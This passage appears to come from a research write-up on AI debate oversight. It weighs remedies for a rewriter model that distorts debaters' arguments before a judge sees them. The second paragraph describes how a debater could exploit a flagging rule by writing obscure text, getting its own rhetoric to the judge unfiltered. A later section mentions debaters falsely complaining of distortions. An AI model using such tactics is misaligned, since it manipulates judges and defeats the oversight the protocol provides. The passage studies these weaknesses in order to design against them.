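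The rewriter could instead flag any passage it can't follow and give it to the judge unchanged. This preserves the specialist steps that a weak model is most likely to spoil, and the flags show the judge which parts to read carefully. In the survival model, if the rewriter flagged 60% of the arguments it would otherwise have spoiled, accuracy would rise from 65.8% to 74.3%. This estimate doesn't account for any rhetoric left in the flagged text.

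The rule rewards obscurity, because a debater can get its own words to the judge, along with any rhetoric it likes, by writing something the rewriter can't follow. The experiment should include debaters who know the rule and try to exploit it. Designers could strip the formatting from flagged passages, or count them double towards a word limit, but either measure would also burden honest debaters whose arguments are difficult.

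This remedy also depends on the rewriter flagging the passages it misunderstands, and it may miss ones like the misrendered kidney-stone argument. Comparing its flags with the fidelity scores can show how many misrendered passages it had flagged. If it flags dense notation but misses familiar words with specialist meanings, the remedy will help mathematical arguments much more than medical ones.

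### Showing the judge both versions

A judge who sees the original beside the restatement can recover a condition that the restatement omits and check whether a quotation is genuine. The restatement can also help the judge find the main claims in a difficult original.

But this brings the rhetoric back, and a warning may not be enough to counter it. In Liu and colleagues' study, only 30% of people correctly identified the side with the rhetorical boost. Of those who did, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the other participants. This gap may overstate the benefit of noticing rhetoric, because people answered the question about bias after reaching a verdict and may have been more willing to call the side they had rejected biased. Step-by-step reasoning is only a partial defence for model judges, as Soumik's test with markdown showed.

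A compromise is to show judges the restatements first, record their provisional verdicts and then reveal the originals. Researchers could see how often judges correct a mistake after reading the originals and how often they abandon a right answer. Giving a provisional verdict might make judges reluctant to change their minds, so another group should see both versions from the start.

### Adding a rebuttal after rewriting

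Debaters could also get one more turn to correct the restatements. They know best what their arguments meant, and an extra turn doesn't require a more trusted model. Rebuttals changed few verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' strongest pairings, but no rewriter had damaged the arguments there, so the debaters had less to repair.

The rewriter may also distort the correction, and the debater could use the turn to make a new argument or to complain about a distortion that never happened. Debaters in a comparison group should get an extra turn without seeing the restatements, to separate the benefit of correcting them from the benefit of arguing more. When a debater disputes a restatement, a program could show the judge the original sentence next to the rewritten one. This would expose a false complaint while revealing very little of the original style.
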